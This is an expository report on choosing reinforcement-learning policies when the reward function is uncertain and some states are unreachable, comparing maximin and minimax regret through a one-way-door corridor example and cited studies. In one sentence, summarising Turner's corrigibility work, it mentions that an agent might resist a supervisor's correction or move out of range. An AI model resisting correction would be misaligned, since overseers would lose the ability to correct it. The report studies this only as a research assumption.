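# Choosing a policy when the reward function is uncertain and some states cannot be reached

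## Decision processes, reachable states and sets of candidate rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions in a partly random world. It has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward function that assigns a number to what happens at each step. In the textbook problem, the agent knows all four and looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible.

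Often nobody can specify the reward function. An agent may know how its actions change the world, but know only that the true reward function belongs to some set of candidates. Two classical criteria for choosing a policy in this case are maximin and minimax regret. Under maximin, the agent chooses the policy whose lowest value across the candidates is highest. Under minimax regret, it compares each policy with the best policy for each candidate, and chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The choice under either criterion depends heavily on which states the agent can reach and which it can return to.

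### States, policies and value

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the usual finite version of the model. This version has finite sets of states and actions, a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward for each such transition, and a probability distribution over starting states. The Markov assumption is that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

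The example from here on is an agent that starts in a corridor. At each step there, it can wait, walk through a door into room A, or walk through another door into room B. Once it enters either room, it stays there permanently. The building also has a third room, U, which no door leads to.

The most general kind of policy maps the whole history of states and actions to a probability for each action. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy never randomises. When the agent knows the reward function, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. This no longer holds when there are several candidate rewards. The agent may then do better by randomising, as Grand-Clément notes, so this report allows policies to randomise.

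There are two common ways to turn a stream of rewards into one number. The discounted value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. The long-run average is the expected total over the first N steps divided by N, in the limit as N grows. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, call it the gain. The two are closely related. If the agent enters room A at once and receives a reward of 1 at every step from step 1 on, the discounted value is γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by 1 − γ gives γ, which tends to the long-run average of 1 as γ tends to 1. Alexander Turner's thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses this limit to extend its normalised values to γ = 1.

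From here on, "value" means long-run average reward unless a discount factor appears. In the corridor, an agent that waits a thousand steps and then enters A still has a value of 1, whereas discounting would multiply its value by γ¹⁰⁰⁰. No finite delay changes the long-run average, but entering the wrong door lowers it.

### Visitation frequencies

One piece of bookkeeping makes uncertainty about rewards much easier to handle than uncertainty about the world. For a given policy, let μ(s, a) be the discounted sum, over all time steps, of the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a. These numbers are the policy's visitation frequencies. Write the expected return as a sum over time steps, write each step's expected reward as a sum over state-action pairs, swap the order of the two sums, and the value of policy π under reward function r becomes

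V(π, r) = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a),

with the sum running over all state-action pairs. The policy enters only through μ, and the reward function enters only through r. So for a fixed policy the value is linear in the reward: double every reward and the value doubles, average two reward functions and the policy's value is the average of its two values.

For each state, the discounted time spent there must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it. These equations, together with the requirement that no frequency is negative, define a polytope (a solid with flat faces) of possible frequencies, whose corners correspond to stationary deterministic policies. Dividing μ(s, a) by the total frequency of state s recovers the policy from its frequencies. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, base their method on this correspondence.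 Choosing a policy amounts to choosing a point in a polytope that the agent can work out without knowing any reward. This would not work if the transition probabilities were uncertain because, as Grand-Clément points out, the polytope would change with them.

For long-run averages, the long-run share of time spent in each state replaces discounted time, and the value stays linear in the reward. If the agent enters A with probability p and B otherwise, its value is p times the reward in A plus 1 − p times the reward in B. But the long-run shares are p for A, 1 − p for B, and zero for the corridor, so the division that recovers a policy from its frequencies fails in the corridor, where the agent makes the only decision that matters. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) handles such problems with two measures, one for the states where the process settles and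 one for the states it passes through first.

### Which states can reach which

If the doors to A and B were ordinary doors and the plan had no room U, an agent in A could be in B two steps later. An MDP is communicating if an agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. The policy may differ for different pairs of states.

The diameter of an MDP is the longest expected travel time from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each ordered pair. In the building with ordinary doors it is 2, the time from A to B. A finite MDP is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an equivalent test, which is that the agent keeps returning to every state under any policy that gives every action some positive probability. A random walker does this in the building with ordinary doors, but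 in the corridor with one-way doors it ends up in A or B and never reaches the other room.

In *REGAL*, Bartlett and Tewari (2009) define an MDP as weakly communicating if its states split into two sets, one in which every state can be reached from every other under some policy, and one that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. For example, the agent might start at the top of a slide that leads into the building with ordinary doors, unable to stop on the slide or return to it. If the agent could stay at the top forever, the MDP would not be weakly communicating, because some policy would never leave the second set.

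An MDP is non-communicating if at least one state cannot reach some other state under any policy. The slide building and the corridor with one-way doors are both non-communicating and have infinite diameter, but a bad decision can do lasting harm only in the corridor. Yu and Heidt distinguish communicating and weakly communicating MDPs, where the agent can always undo a mistake apart from its temporary effects, from all other MDPs. In those other MDPs, the state space can break up into regions that the agent cannot re-enter after leaving, or cannot leave after entering.

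A short argument in Turner shows why mistakes in a communicating MDP do not reduce the best long-run average reward the agent can still attain. For any two states s and s′, some policy gets the agent from s to s′ with at least some fixed positive probability within a bounded number of steps. If the agent fails, it tries again from wherever it has ended up, so the probability that it never arrives is zero. The trip does not affect the long-run average, so the best attainable average from s is at least as good as from s′. The same argument holds with the states swapped, so the two best averages are equal for every reward function. The argument fails in the corridor because the agent cannot get from B to A. If the reward per step is 1 in A and 0 in B, the best attainable average is 1 from A and 0 from B.

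The term "multichain" can be confusing because it is used in two senses. Strictly, an MDP is multichain if some stationary policy can settle into more than one separate region. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) gives a small example in which adding one action, staying put in a particular state, is enough to produce this. An MDP can be multichain in this sense without trapping the agent. In the building with ordinary doors, the policy "never leave A, never leave B" can settle into either of two separate regions, although the agent could walk out at any time. Other papers use the word for the most general class of MDPs. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), for example, treats weakly communicating MDPs as a subset of multichain ones. For questions about irreversibility, the communicating vocabulary is safer because it describes what the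 agent could do under some policy.

### Two meanings of "unreachable"

Room U is unreachable from the start. Unreachable states are common in practice, usually because a designer defined the state space broadly. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of the video game Breakout, where a brick wall with a hole in its middle is a valid image but never occurs in a game that starts with a full wall. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must climb out of a valley, the usual state space includes a car moving right at the left edge of the track, a state it could reach only by coming from beyond the edge.

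Unreachable states are a problem for an agent that does not know the transitions. Some learning algorithms assume that any state they have not visited might have a high reward. Fruit and colleagues show that such algorithms keep trying to reach states that cannot be reached, so the total reward they lose grows in proportion to time. An agent that knows the transitions does not have this problem, because the visitation frequency of U is zero under every policy and the reward in U therefore adds nothing to any policy's value.

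The agent can reach room B from the corridor but not from room A. The frequency of B is positive under some policies and zero under others, so the reward there matters a great deal to an agent choosing between doors. Yu and Heidt mention a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb back up, or takes a risky route and damages its own parts. Before descending, the robot could reach everything at the top of the slope. An agent already inside A can no more reach room B than room U, so it matters whether one measures a loss from the corridor or from room A.

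### Where candidate reward sets come from

Regan and Boutilier give three reasons why people find it hard to write down a reward function. They have to turn preferences into exact numbers, they have to do so for every state and action, and they tend to confuse how good a state is in itself with how good it is as a route to other states. For example, someone asked how much it is worth to stand in the corridor, in front of two doors, may include the value of where the doors lead. A user or an expert can often give bounds instead, such as that a step in A is worth between 0 and 2, and answers to questions tighten these bounds. The set of candidate rewards is then a polytope. Since value is linear in the reward, the worst candidate for a given policy can always be found at one of the polytope's corners.

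Demonstrations are another source. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, but *Reward Compatibility* (2025) stresses that many reward functions are consistent with an expert's policy even when that policy is known exactly. These functions form the feasible set. If an expert who is acting optimally walks into B, then B's reward is at least as high as that of A or the corridor. The demonstration gives no information about U, which no demonstrator can reach. It also does not show how much better B is, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change the optimal policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several demonstrators, none of them optimal. Earlier work used extra suboptimal demonstrations to shrink the feasible set, whereas this paper aims to recover the ground-truth reward set itself.

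A set of candidate rewards can also come from competing designs. An engineer drafts a reward function with certain situations in mind, and several different functions would have worked equally well in those situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) therefore treats the draft as evidence about the true reward and infers a probability distribution over a set of possible rewards. The worst-case criteria need only the set, which makes them attractive to someone who has no idea what probabilities to assign, but also means that a single far-fetched candidate can strongly affect the choice of policy.

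### When the agent finds out

A candidate set describes what the agent knows at the start. What it can achieve also depends on whether it learns more, and when.

The true reward may never be revealed, as in the basic maximin and minimax regret problems. The agent commits to a policy that can respond to states, but the states give no information about the reward, so the uncertainty about it never changes.

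Alternatively, the agent may learn by observing rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines a policy as a function of observed rewards as well as states and actions. It also shows that if the reward signal can be corrupted in any way, then for every true reward function there is an opposite one, with a matching corruption, that produces exactly the same observations. The agent then can't tell the two apart from the rewards it observes. In the corridor, even an uncorrupted signal can come too late, because if every candidate assigns zero reward there, all the informative rewards are behind the doors.

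A person may also supply the true reward later. Turner studies an idealised version called perfect corrigibility, in which a supervisor can replace the agent's policy with any other policy after some number of steps. The thesis calls this assumption optimistic because no real supervisor could install an optimal policy for every possible reward, and the agent might resist correction or move out of range. Making the assumption anyway isolates the effect of irreversible moves. An agent still waiting in the corridor when the supervisor intervenes can enter the right room, but an agent already in A cannot reach B if B turns out to be the right one.

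### The corridor's payoffs, and regret

The example needs three candidate rewards. Under r1, room A pays 1 per step and room B pays 0. Under r2, room A pays 0 and room B pays 10. Under r3, only room U pays. The corridor pays nothing under any of them. When the true reward is never revealed, the deterministic policies that matter have these values:

| Policy | r1 | r2 | r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
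| Enter B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best attainable value | 1 | 10 | 0 |

A policy that enters A with probability p and B otherwise has value p under r1, 10(1 − p) under r2 and 0 under r3.

For a given reward function, the regret of a policy is the value of the best policy for that reward function minus the value of the policy chosen:

Regret(π, r) = max V(π′, r) − V(π, r),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′ from the same starting point. Entering A has regret 10 − 0 = 10 if r2 is true and no regret if r1 is true. Entering B has regret 1 − 0 = 1 if r1 is true. The comparison is always with something the agent could have done from the corridor, so the large rewards one might imagine in U never enter into it.

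In papers on reinforcement learning, "regret" has a slightly different meaning. It is usually the reward a learner has missed so far because it did not yet know its environment. Bartlett and Tewari define it as the optimal average reward times the number of steps, minus the reward the learner has collected. They observe that no guarantee on this quantity is possible for MDPs in general, since the learner may end up in a state from which it cannot reach the good states. The regret in the corridor example does not depend on learning or elapsed time, since an agent that knows the building perfectly can incur all of it in one step by choosing between two doors.

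## Maximin: choosing the highest guaranteed value

With R for the candidate reward set, a maximin agent solves

max over π of [ min over r in R of V(π, r) ].

A policy's guaranteed value is its lowest value under any of the candidate reward functions, which Regan and Boutilier call its security level. Maximin chooses a policy with the highest guaranteed value. If that value is v, the agent can count on an expected value of at least v only if the true reward function is one of the candidates.

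The argument for maximin is strongest when mistakes are very harmful and nobody has good grounds for choosing a prior, meaning probabilities assigned in advance. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a maximin agent on a two-armed slot machine. One arm pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the better arm also has some chance of losing 1,000. The maximin agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world. When 99% of worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4%, compared with 65% for a greedy Bayesian agent whose prior gave risky worlds a probability of 1%. A greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the maximin agent.

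When 99% of worlds were safe, the maximin agent's caution gave it a median total loss of about 40 relative to the best policy, compared with 0.4 for a greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The agent in this experiment is uncertain about the environment, because it does not know whether an arm hides a trap, whereas the agent in the corridor knows the building and is uncertain only about the reward.

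### A game against an adversary

Maximin has the same solution as a zero-sum game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary picks a candidate reward to minimise the agent's value. Randomising can help because the adversary knows the agent's policy but not the outcomes of the agent's random choices.

Take the corridor with r1 and r2 only. Each room pays nothing under one of the two rewards, so no deterministic policy guarantees more than 0. If the agent instead enters A with probability p and B otherwise, raising p increases its value under r1, which is p, and reduces its value under r2, which is 10(1 − p). The lower of the two is highest when they are equal:

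p = 10(1 − p), which gives p = 10/11.

The guaranteed value is then 10/11, or about 0.91. The agent usually enters the room with the smaller prize, because B's prize is ten times as large and needs only a tenth of the other room's probability to give the same expected value. An agent that thought r1 and r2 equally likely would always enter B and expect 5. Regan and Boutilier describe maximin policies as conservative, and here the guaranteed value is less than a fifth of what that agent would expect.

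The adversary can randomise too. If it picks r1 with probability 10/11 and r2 with probability 1/11, both doors are worth 10/11, so no policy can do better than 10/11 against this mixture. Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*, call such a mixture the least favourable prior, a term from statistics. They also show why an obvious way of finding it fails, in which the agent and the adversary take turns responding to each other's latest choice. In our example, the agent enters A, the adversary switches to r2, the agent switches to B, the adversary switches back to r1, and the cycle repeats forever. In fictitious play, each side responds instead to the average of the other's past choices, and these averages converge to a solution of the game. Eysenbach and colleagues found a maximin policy this way in a simulated navigation task with a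 moving point, while the turn-taking method never converged. Neither method solved a harder version with a car.

To get the highest guaranteed value, the agent has to use the right mixture of optimal responses to the least favourable prior. "Always enter A" is also an optimal response to that prior, with an expected value of 10/11, but its guaranteed value is 0.

One-way doors also change what the guarantee means. The figure of 10/11 is an average over the agent's coin flip, and the agent flips only once. If r2 is true, it has a 10/11 chance of staying in A forever and receiving nothing. With ordinary doors, the maximin value is also 10/11, but the agent could receive that average in every run by alternating between the rooms in ever longer stays and spending 10/11 of its time in A.

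### Adding a reward that only room U pays

Adding r3 makes the worst-case value of every policy 0. Under r3, only the unreachable room gives reward, so every policy has value 0, and no policy has a value below 0 under r1 or r2. Maximin therefore ranks the 10/11 mixture equal to entering A, entering B and waiting in the corridor forever.

More generally, suppose some candidate gives every policy the same value c. A policy's guaranteed value is then the lower of c and its lowest value under the other candidates. This removes only the differences above c, so all policies tie if none falls below c.

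For example, suppose r1 gives a reward of −3 per step in room B instead of 0. The policy that enters A with probability p now has value p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 under r1, which is negative when p is below 3/4. Maximin still rules out those policies, but all the others have a guaranteed value of 0, so it gives no reason to enter A rather than wait forever. So when one candidate rewards only unreachable states, maximin can rule out policies that risk a value below c, but it can't favor a policy for achieving more than c under the other candidates.

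The same thing can happen without an unreachable room. A candidate that gives zero reward everywhere has the same effect as r3. Separate lower and upper bounds on the reward of each state and action can also have this effect. Visitation frequencies are never negative, so every policy does worst when all rewards are at their lower bounds. Maximin then amounts to ordinary planning with the lower bounds, and the upper bounds have no effect. If A is worth between 0 and 2 per step, B between 0 and 10, and the corridor exactly 0, every policy ties at 0. Regan and Boutilier used separate bounds of this kind in their experiments on random MDPs. Measured against the true reward, the maximin policies did much worse than policies chosen by minimax regret.

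### Dropping the candidate or subtracting a reference value

One could reply that r3 should not count, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer any policy to another. The agent knows the transitions, so it can compute the highest and lowest values that any policy attains under each candidate reward and delete the candidate if the two are equal. In the corridor, this restores the 10/11 mixture.

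The repair is fragile, however. If r3 is replaced with a reward function that pays 0.001 per step in A and a very large reward in U, the agent can influence its value under this candidate, so the rule keeps it. The guaranteed value is now the lowest of p, 10(1 − p) and 0.001p, and the best policy enters A with probability of about 0.9999. If the 0.001 is in B instead, the best policy enters A with probability of about 0.001. The location of this tiny reward therefore determines whether the agent almost always enters A or almost always enters B, even though nearly all of the candidate's reward is in U, which the agent cannot reach.

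Deleting r3 helps even less when the candidate set is a polytope, as it is when the candidates come from bounds or demonstrations. A mixture with weight ε on r1 and 1 − ε on r3 gives the agent a value of εp, which approaches 0 as ε shrinks. Removing only r3 leaves all these mixtures in the set. The agent would have to remove a whole region around r3, and maximin does not determine how large that region should be.

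Another reply is to subtract a reference value from each policy's value before looking for the worst case. Subtracting the value of waiting changes nothing in the corridor, because waiting is worth 0 under all three candidates. Subtracting the best attainable value for each candidate gives minus the regret. Every policy still scores 0 under r3, but 0 is now the highest possible score, so the worst case depends only on r1 and r2. An agent that does this is using minimax regret instead of maximin. Adding 1 to every reward under r3 would also break the tie without changing which policies are best under any candidate, so the tie depends partly on where each candidate's zero lies.

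### Maxmin learning from experts

In applications, the usefulness of maximin depends on the candidate set of reward functions. In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) build this set from an expert's demonstrations. They assume that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of k known features of that state, such as its terrain type, with unknown weights between −1 and 1. They also assume that the expert is nearly optimal, so weights are consistent with the demonstrations if the expert's value under them is within ε of the best attainable value. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed value over all consistent weights.

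The difficulty is computational, since the set of agent policies and the set of consistent weights can both have exponentially many corners. Huang and colleagues handle this with a solver for ordinary MDPs. To test some weights, they solve the MDP for those weights and compare the optimal value with the expert's. If the expert's value is more than ε lower, the comparison gives an inequality that the weights violate. The ellipsoid method, a classical algorithm for linear programs, needs only tests of this kind, so it finds an exact maximin policy in polynomial time.

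That method is slow in practice, so the paper also gives an iterative one. In each round, the agent computes the best policy for the sum of the adversary's past weights plus random noise. The adversary picks the consistent weights that are worst for the sum of the agent's past policies, also with noise. After T rounds, the agent chooses one of its T policies at random. With high probability, the gap between this mixture's guaranteed value and the best possible guaranteed value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

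The maximin agent may act differently from the expert. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the expert's route is worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while a different route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice, so the maximin agent takes the other route, which guarantees 90 rather than 70.

In their main experiment, the expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain. The agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid that also contained a fifth type. It avoided the fifth type completely and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the expert, whereas a comparison agent that gave the new terrain a random weight crossed it. A second experiment used cartpole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, with a blue block and a yellow block added to the track. The agent avoided both blocks when its demonstrations came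 from an expert who had met only the blue block and kept away from it. When Huang and colleagues added an expert who had crossed the yellow block, the agent moved over that block too.

These results concern avoiding unknown harms, which maximin can still do when one candidate reward function treats all policies alike. The set defined by Huang and colleagues always contains such a candidate, the reward of zero everywhere, because any expert is optimal under it. The guaranteed value therefore cannot exceed 0 unless the agent has further information that rules out this reward.

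The corridor is a harder case because all policies can tie under maximin. Suppose the corridor and the three rooms each have their own feature, and the expert walks into B. A weight of −1 on all four features is consistent with this and gives every policy a value of −1. No allowed weights can give less, so every policy has the same guaranteed value. The grid experiment probably avoids this tie because routes differ in length. An expert who makes a detour to stay on good terrain would be far from optimal if all terrain were equally bad.

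Shared features can help with room U by ruling out some candidate rewards. If U and A had exactly the same features, no candidate could reward U without rewarding A, so the set would exclude r3 but still include the zero reward.

### Percentiles and the k worst of N

Softer versions of maximin let the agent disregard some bad cases, or give them less weight, according to how likely they are. The percentile criterion of Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, is a compromise between optimism and pessimism. Given a probability distribution over candidates and a level η, the agent solves

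maximise y over policies π, subject to P(V(π, r) ≥ y) ≥ η.

In other words, it seeks the highest value that it can reach with probability at least η.

Suppose r1 and r2 each have probability 0.45 and r3 has probability 0.1. With η = 0.9, the agent can ignore r3, and its best policy is again the 10/11 mixture. If r3 has probability 0.2, no policy reaches a positive value with probability 0.9, so all policies again tie at 0. The criterion also lacks the guarantee that makes maximin attractive. Regan and Boutilier object that it neither bounds performance nor makes full use of the prior.

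Percentile optimisation is also hard to compute. *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, by Chen and Bowling, cites a proof by Delage that it is NP-hard in general, although it is tractable when the uncertainty about rewards is Gaussian. The paper proposes a family of objectives that an agent can optimise efficiently. To score a policy, the agent draws N reward functions from the distribution, evaluates the policy under each, and averages the k lowest values. The score is the expected value of this average. It equals the ordinary average over the prior when k = N, and approaches the worst case when k = 1 and N is large. More generally, for large N, it approximates the average over the worst k/N of cases, which financial economists call conditional value at risk.

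Chen and Bowling also show that when only the reward is uncertain and the agent does not observe rewards as it acts, it needs to know only the current state and time step, and does not need to remember its history.

The k-of-N score handles r3 better than the percentile criterion does. With k = 1, N = 20 and a probability of 0.1 for r3, all twenty draws avoid r3 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In the other 88% of cases the lowest value is 0 for every policy, so only the 12% can affect the choice, and in those cases the 10/11 mixture is best. Including r3 therefore lowers every score without creating a tie. Making r3 more likely shrinks the differences between policies' scores, but they disappear only if r3 is certain. Unlike maximin, the k-of-N score requires a prior.

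Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, learn the distribution instead of asking someone to supply it. They train many neural networks to predict rewards in familiar situations, each with a different random start and order of examples. The networks agree where they have data and tend to disagree elsewhere, so each one serves as a candidate reward. The agent then improves its policy as follows:

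1. It draws N networks and finds the k under which its current policy does worst.
2. It averages those k rewards and calculates how much better each action would have done than the current policy.
3. It adds these advantages to a running total and makes actions with larger positive totals more likely.

The experiments used 2,000 networks, enough for 100 rounds with N = 20. In the simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit. It earns 1 for naming the digit correctly, 0 for naming it incorrectly, and 0.25 for choosing an eleventh action, "ask for help". When Mohammedalamen and colleagues showed it pictures of clothing, an agent that trusted a single network asked for help less than 2% of the time. The 1-of-20 agent asked 29% of the time when it had to find one policy for all the pictures together, and 89% when it planned for each picture separately. When it planned separately for each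 picture of a letter, it asked 68% of the time. On familiar digits, it asked less than 2% of the time, and all the policies were between 96.9% and 99.4% accurate.

Nobody told the agent that asking for help was safe. The paper's earlier version, by Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), explains that all the networks learn the same constant reward for this action, so their predictions for it match even on unfamiliar images. Their predictions for the other actions vary, and the worst few are low. Caution therefore depends on what the networks have learned. When the 2025 experiments added noise to the rewards and used only 1% of the digit images, greater robustness no longer made the agent more cautious, because the networks had too little data to learn that asking for help gives a small, steady reward. With 10% of the images, greater robustness again made the agent more cautious.

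In other tasks, the safe choice was less obvious. In one, higher-numbered answers brought a larger reward when right and a larger penalty when wrong, and the robust agents shifted towards lower-numbered answers on unfamiliar pictures. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added a help action that was sometimes unavailable, with a penalty for using it at those times, the robust agents used it only when it was available.

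The last task was a small driving simulation. Obstacles appeared only beside the road during training, but also on it during the test. Agents that optimised the average over the networks almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. The more robust agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds, because some of the networks predicted that collisions on the road would be as bad as collisions beside it. The simulation had to be small because the method stores a separate choice for every state and evaluates each policy exactly. The method also requires known transitions.

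## Minimax regret: limiting the loss against the best policy for each reward

Maximin fails in the corridor because no policy can earn anything under r3, so r3 sets the worst case for every policy. Minimax regret avoids this by comparing policies only with each other, under one reward function at a time. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested the criterion in 1954, but Regan and Boutilier note that he did not endorse it. In 2009, Regan and Boutilier applied it to MDPs with uncertain rewards, as did Huan Xu and Shie Mannor.

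### The definition and the case for it

Write r·μ for the value under r of the policy with visitation frequencies μ. Regan and Boutilier define the criterion in three stages:

1. The regret of μ under r is the most that any policy could gain over it: max over ν of (r·ν − r·μ).
2. The maximum regret of μ is its largest regret over all r in the candidate reward set R.
3. The minimax regret policy is the μ with the smallest maximum regret.

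This is again a game against an adversary, who sees the agent's policy and then chooses the reward function whose best policy beats the agent's by the most. If the agent's maximum regret is δ, no other policy has an expected value more than δ higher, whichever candidate reward function is true. Maximising the average value over a prior gives no such bound.

The argument for minimax regret is that a policy should be penalized only for falling short of what another policy could have achieved. As Regan and Boutilier put it, a policy is penalized under a reward function r only if some other policy has a higher value under r. Maximin, by contrast, counts a reward function that is bad for every policy against all of them.

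### The corridor again

An agent that enters A with probability p and B otherwise has regret 1 − p under r1 and 10 − 10(1 − p) = 10p under r2. Raising p lowers the former and raises the latter, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

1 − p = 10p, which gives p = 1/11.

The maximum regret is then 10/11, or about 0.91. Waiting forever has a regret of 10 under r2, and including it in the mixture with any positive probability raises the maximum regret.

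| Policy | Value under r1 | Value under r2 | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Enter B | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximin (p = 10/11) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 9.09 |
| Minimax regret (p = 1/11) | 0.09 | 9.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Unlike the maximin agent, which evens out the two values, the minimax regret agent evens out the two losses. It gives up most of the small prize to secure most of the large one, so its guaranteed value is 0.09, compared with 0.91 for maximin. Someone who needs a minimum reward under every candidate therefore still has a reason to prefer maximin.

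In both games, the adversary's best mixture is r1 with probability 10/11 and r2 with probability 1/11. Once the adversary fixes its mixture, the expected best attainable value is the same for every policy, so the policies that minimize expected regret also maximize expected value.

Adding r3 doesn't change any policy's maximum regret, since every policy has zero regret under it. The variants of r3 that caused problems for maximin are harmless too. If a candidate gives a reward of 0.001 in A and a very large reward in U, no policy has a regret above 0.001 under it. A mixture with weight ε on r1 and 1 − ε on r3 gives a regret of ε(1 − p), which is never more than the regret under r1. More generally, adding mixtures of candidates never raises a policy's maximum regret. For any fixed rival policy ν, the gap r·ν − r·μ is linear in r, so its maximum over all mixtures occurs at one of the original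 candidates.

Minimax regret also uses the upper bounds on rewards, which maximin ignored. Suppose again that A is worth between 0 and 2 per step, B between 0 and 10, and the corridor exactly 0. Every policy tied under maximin. Under minimax regret, the worst cases are a regret of 2(1 − p) when A is worth 2 and B is worth 0, and a regret of 10p when A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. The two are equal at p = 1/6, which minimizes the maximum regret at 5/3. A later section examines how these probabilities depend on the scale of each candidate reward and on the agent's options.

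### A linear programme and an adversary

Because the value is linear in the visitation frequencies, the whole problem fits into one linear programme:

minimise δ, subject to r·ν − r·μ ≤ δ for every r in R and every policy ν,

where μ must also satisfy the flow equations that make it a valid set of frequencies. The difficulty is the number of constraints, which is infinite as written. Only the corners of R matter, each paired with its own best policy, but a polytope can have far too many corners to list.

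Regan and Boutilier therefore generate constraints as they need them:

1. Solve the programme with only a few reward-policy pairs as constraints. This "master problem" gives a policy and a value of δ.
2. Find the reward and rival policy that beat this policy by the most, out of all possible pairs.
3. If they beat it by no more than δ, stop, since no missing constraint can matter.
4. Otherwise, add the pair as a new constraint and return to step 1.

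In the corridor, suppose the agent starts with "enter A". The adversary replies with r2 and "enter B", which gives a regret of 10 and adds the constraint 10p ≤ δ. Solving the master problem then gives p = 0 and δ = 0. The adversary replies with r1 and "enter A", which adds the constraint 1 − p ≤ δ. With both constraints, the solution is p = 1/11 and δ = 10/11, and the adversary has no reply with a higher regret. Constraint generation keeps all earlier replies, so it avoids the endless cycle of the turn-taking method.

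The adversary's step takes the most computation. For maximin, finding the worst reward for a fixed policy means minimising r·μ, which is linear in r. For regret, the adversary chooses both r and ν, so the objective contains products of the two unknowns. Regan and Boutilier turn this into a mixed-integer programme, a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each state-action pair gets a variable that is 1 if the adversary's policy takes that action and 0 otherwise, and exactly one action per state gets a 1. Further constraints make each state's value equal the value of its chosen action.

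Solving this exactly was practical only for small MDPs. On random problems with five actions, computing time grew faster than linearly with the number of states. Regan and Boutilier also tried letting the 0-1 variables take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear programme. The error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%, and each calculation took less than three seconds on a server-allocation problem with 90 states and 10 actions. This approximation can miss the worst reward, so it gives only a lower bound on minimax regret. Regan and Boutilier accepted this because they mainly wanted to use minimax regret to decide which questions to ask a user.

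### Why dynamic programming gives the wrong answer

Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve an MDP, works backwards, optimizing one decision at a time. If we applied it to regret, the adversary could choose a new reward function at each step, even though only one reward function is true.

For example, suppose an agent passes two junctions in turn and cares about its total reward. At the first junction, turning left gives a reward of 10 if rL is the true reward function, and turning right gives 1 if rR is. At the second, turning left gives 1 under rL and turning right gives 10 under rR. An agent that turns left and then right gets 10 under either candidate, and the best policy for either gets 11, so its maximum regret is 1. If the adversary can change the reward function between junctions, each junction becomes a separate copy of the corridor problem, and the agent hedges at both, with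 a regret of 10/11 each time. The resulting policy has a true maximum regret of 20/11, or about 1.82. It does worse because it ignores that only one candidate is true, so a small loss under one and a small loss under the other can never both occur.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, tried to keep as much of dynamic programming as possible. They work with problems in which an agent must reach a goal at low cost and in which both the costs and the transitions are uncertain. For a single known model, they show that regret obeys a recursion:

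regret(s) = Σ π(s, a) [gap(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) regret(s′)].

The gap is the expected return lost by taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, instead of acting optimally from the start. A policy's regret is thus the expected sum of the gaps along its path.

Rigter and colleagues limit the adversary's power by making it keep the same model for n steps at a time, while the agent plans in blocks of the same length. With n = 1, the adversary can switch at every step. As n grows, the problem approaches true minimax regret, and multiplying n by a whole number never raises the calculated upper bound on regret. In the junction example, n = 2 is enough to find the right policy. Larger blocks take more computing time, which can grow exponentially with the number of states reachable within a block.

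The tests used simulated medical treatment, a disaster-rescue grid and an underwater glider in forecast currents of the Norwegian Sea. Longer blocks lowered the maximum regret, and the method generally did much better than earlier approximations. An exact mixed-integer programme for policies that depend only on the current state came closest to its performance, but did not finish within 600 seconds on the medical problem.

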